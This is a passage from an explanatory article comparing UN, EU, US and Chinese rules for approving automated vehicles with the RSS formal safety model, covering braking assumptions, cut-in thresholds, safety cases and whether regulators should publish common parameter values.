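The text published by UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, sets a minimum time gap for speeds up to 60 km/h, which increases with speed. For a passenger car at 60 km/h, this gap is 1.6 s, or 26.7 m. At the same speed, RSS requires 22.5 m with the values from the car-following example. Above 60 km/h, the car must keep the distance that national traffic rules require.

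The car must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that "decelerates up to its full braking performance", unless that vehicle has just cut in too close. The requirement doesn't cap this braking at 1 g, so if a lead vehicle on racing tyres brakes at 1.2 g, the developer cannot excuse a collision by saying that the vehicle braked harder than the model assumed. A developer using RSS would therefore do better to set the lead vehicle's maximum braking to 12 m/s² than to 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

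For cut-ins, the regulation uses the time to collision at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. If w is the difference in speed, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever this time is longer than

w / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

provided that the other car keeps its speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. The fraction comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 s allows for delay.

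Suppose a car at 15 m/s cuts in ahead of an ego vehicle at 25 m/s. The regulation's formula gives 1.18 s, which is a gap of 11.8 m at the closing speed of 10 m/s. Under RSS, the situation is already dangerous at any gap below 61 m. The RSS distance determines when a car must begin to respond, whereas the regulation's is used to decide which collisions are inexcusable.

A car can follow the RSS rules and still fail this requirement. If it responds only when the gap is 11.8 m, accelerates for half a second as RSS allows and then brakes at 0.6 g, it hits the other car at a relative speed of 7.4 m/s, or 27 km/h. To pass, it has to respond while the other car is still moving over, or brake sooner and harder than RSS requires. The two-car theorem does not cover a start from that gap, so the developer needs a separate calculation or test.

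### The EU's public values and the right to deviate

The EU goes further in publishing values. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that serve a fixed area or route, or that park themselves. Its 2022 text repeats the requirement about a fully braking lead vehicle, and its cut-in rule is slightly stricter than the UN's. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid a collision when the time to collision is 1.64 s or more, while the threshold under Regulation 157 is 1.74 s.

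Several of the values are assumptions about other people, which IEEE 2846 leaves to developers. For example, when an automated vehicle turns into a road, the manufacturer may assume that drivers with priority react within 1.5 s and may have to brake at up to 3 m/s². At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. That walking speed, 1.4 m/s, is below the 1.5 m/s average that IEEE's overview quotes for crosswalks without signals. For faster pedestrians, the vehicle may switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if it can no longer avoid one and the manufacturer can show that the switch makes people safer.

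A manufacturer may depart from the published values if it documents its own assumptions, supports them with data from vehicles in service, and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. This is a sensible compromise between fixed numbers and free choice, but a developer of a new kind of vehicle has little such data before the public starts using those vehicles. The regulation also advises manufacturers not to limit the values for critical scenarios to those already observed in databases. A manufacturer following this advice would not set the lead vehicle's limit at the hardest braking in one recording.

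The Commission also suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This is ten times stricter than the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave for American drivers, and a hundred times less strict than the target they proposed. If road driving were the only evidence, a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving eight hours a day, would need about ten years without a death to support the Commission's target at 95 per cent confidence.

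An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports. The original scheme capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, according to Europalov. The Commission chose valet parking as the first use to exempt from this cap.

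### The global rules and national practice

The UN forum adopted two instruments in June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies one as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of it into their own law. The other, numbered 185 in draft, is a regulation that lets one country approve a vehicle and others recognise the approval. It was still in its six-month objection period in early December 2026, so it can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

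Both rely mainly on the manufacturer's argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that both depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line performance metric". The overall standard is to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

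Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the draft's provisions on testing, which require a manufacturer to explain how it selects scenarios to give reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries, and to state the metrics and targets it used. Assessors then look at simulation, track and road tests together. For the motorway case, a developer might divide the ODD by speed, gap and the lead vehicle's braking, and show that tests reached every combination that can occur. But under the quoted provisions, the manufacturer chooses the metric and the target, and a coarse division is easier to cover than a fine one.

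Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also claims that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation. None of the provisions it quotes excludes mileage, and one includes real-world testing in the combined assessment.

Officials are still working out how to apply the human-driver standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal from May under which manufacturers would explain how they interpret the standard, using a reference driver, a description of good behaviour or another approach. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A new UN working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. Its agenda, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes safety cases, the human-driver standard and end-to-end systems, which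 use learned software for the whole path from sensors to driving commands.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and do not need federal approval of the driving system before sale. In January, the road safety agency NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft UN global regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that cannot incorporate the final regulation must tell the UN forum why. Meanwhile, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA spent the first half of the year working to reduce regulatory requirements for manufacturers. The agency does require incident reports on automated vehicles, and in 2026 it sought to renew that requirement in a streamlined form, according to an NHTSA notice.

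China's representative told a UN working party in January that the country had used the global draft as a basis for its national regulation and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer that sells in Europe, America and China may therefore need one body of evidence for three quite different procedures.

### Whether a regulator accepts a proof

Neither Regulation 157 nor the EU regulation requires RSS or any other named formal model, but a developer can still submit a proof. The global rules let manufacturers choose how to argue their case. The EU regulation lists several methods for analysing hazards, such as fault trees, which trace a possible accident back to its causes, and also allows "any similar process". It separately permits mathematical models for verifying the safety concept if the manufacturer shows they are valid for the scenario.

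A proof would not replace the rest of the assessment. The authority must still test the vehicle on a track and check its behaviour in real traffic, and under the regulation simulation cannot substitute for the required physical tests. The authority also spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has built what the documents describe. For the motorway case, an assessor could accept the theorem for sub-claim 1 and then ask to test a car with worn tyres on a wet track.

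An assessor who has never used KeYmaera X cannot easily judge whether the program it checked resembles the car. The developer could help by submitting a plain-language list of premises, the file that reproduces the proof, and a table linking each premise to a measurement. The assessor can then rely on the software to check the algebra and concentrate on the premises, where a false claim is most likely.

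### One public model or a case from each developer

Some people want regulators to adopt a common formal model with public parameter values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS for that purpose, with provable compliance and clear responsibility after a crash as the main benefits. Weast also wanted government and industry to agree on the assumptions. Their employers, Mobileye and Intel, had a commercial interest in RSS, but the case for public values doesn't depend on that interest. Without public values, a driver cannot find out what braking limit the car behind assumes. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer keeps its confidential analyses and shows them only to the authority.

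Common values would also make it harder for developers to choose convenient evidence. NCC Group's *Goal-based regulation* warns that a broad goal such as "safer than a human driver" encourages companies to cherry-pick data and claim they have met it. The consultancy proposes a detailed argument covering different types of accident and vulnerable people, not a common model. Still, a developer that must use a published braking limit cannot lower it to shorten the following distance.

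Others want each developer to argue its own case. The British proposal takes this approach to the human-driver standard. A related draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says that no single approach should be presumed better, because the right one depends on the safety concept and the structure of the argument. Loba and colleagues object to a checklist mentality, in which a company claims safety because it has met every listed requirement. A company could satisfy an official RSS formula and claim its car was safe even though the sensors missed motorcycles. A fixed model might also be better suited to a car that explicitly calculates gaps than to one in which a neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking.

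Developers whose vehicles use the same roads face the same traffic, so there is little reason for one to assume that other cars can brake at up to 0.8 g and another to assume 1 g. A regulator could publish a single limit and revise it as fleets report harder braking. The ego vehicle's response time and braking vary by design, and its maker can measure them. A developer with a better method than RSS should be free to use it, provided its car can cope with a lead vehicle braking at the published limit.

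The EU's approach is close to this division, since it publishes values and lets manufacturers justify exceptions. Its weakness is that the public may never see the exceptions. If a company persuades an authority that it is enough to assume the car ahead brakes at no more than 0.8 g, other developers need to know, because their cars may brake at 1 g in front of that company's cars.
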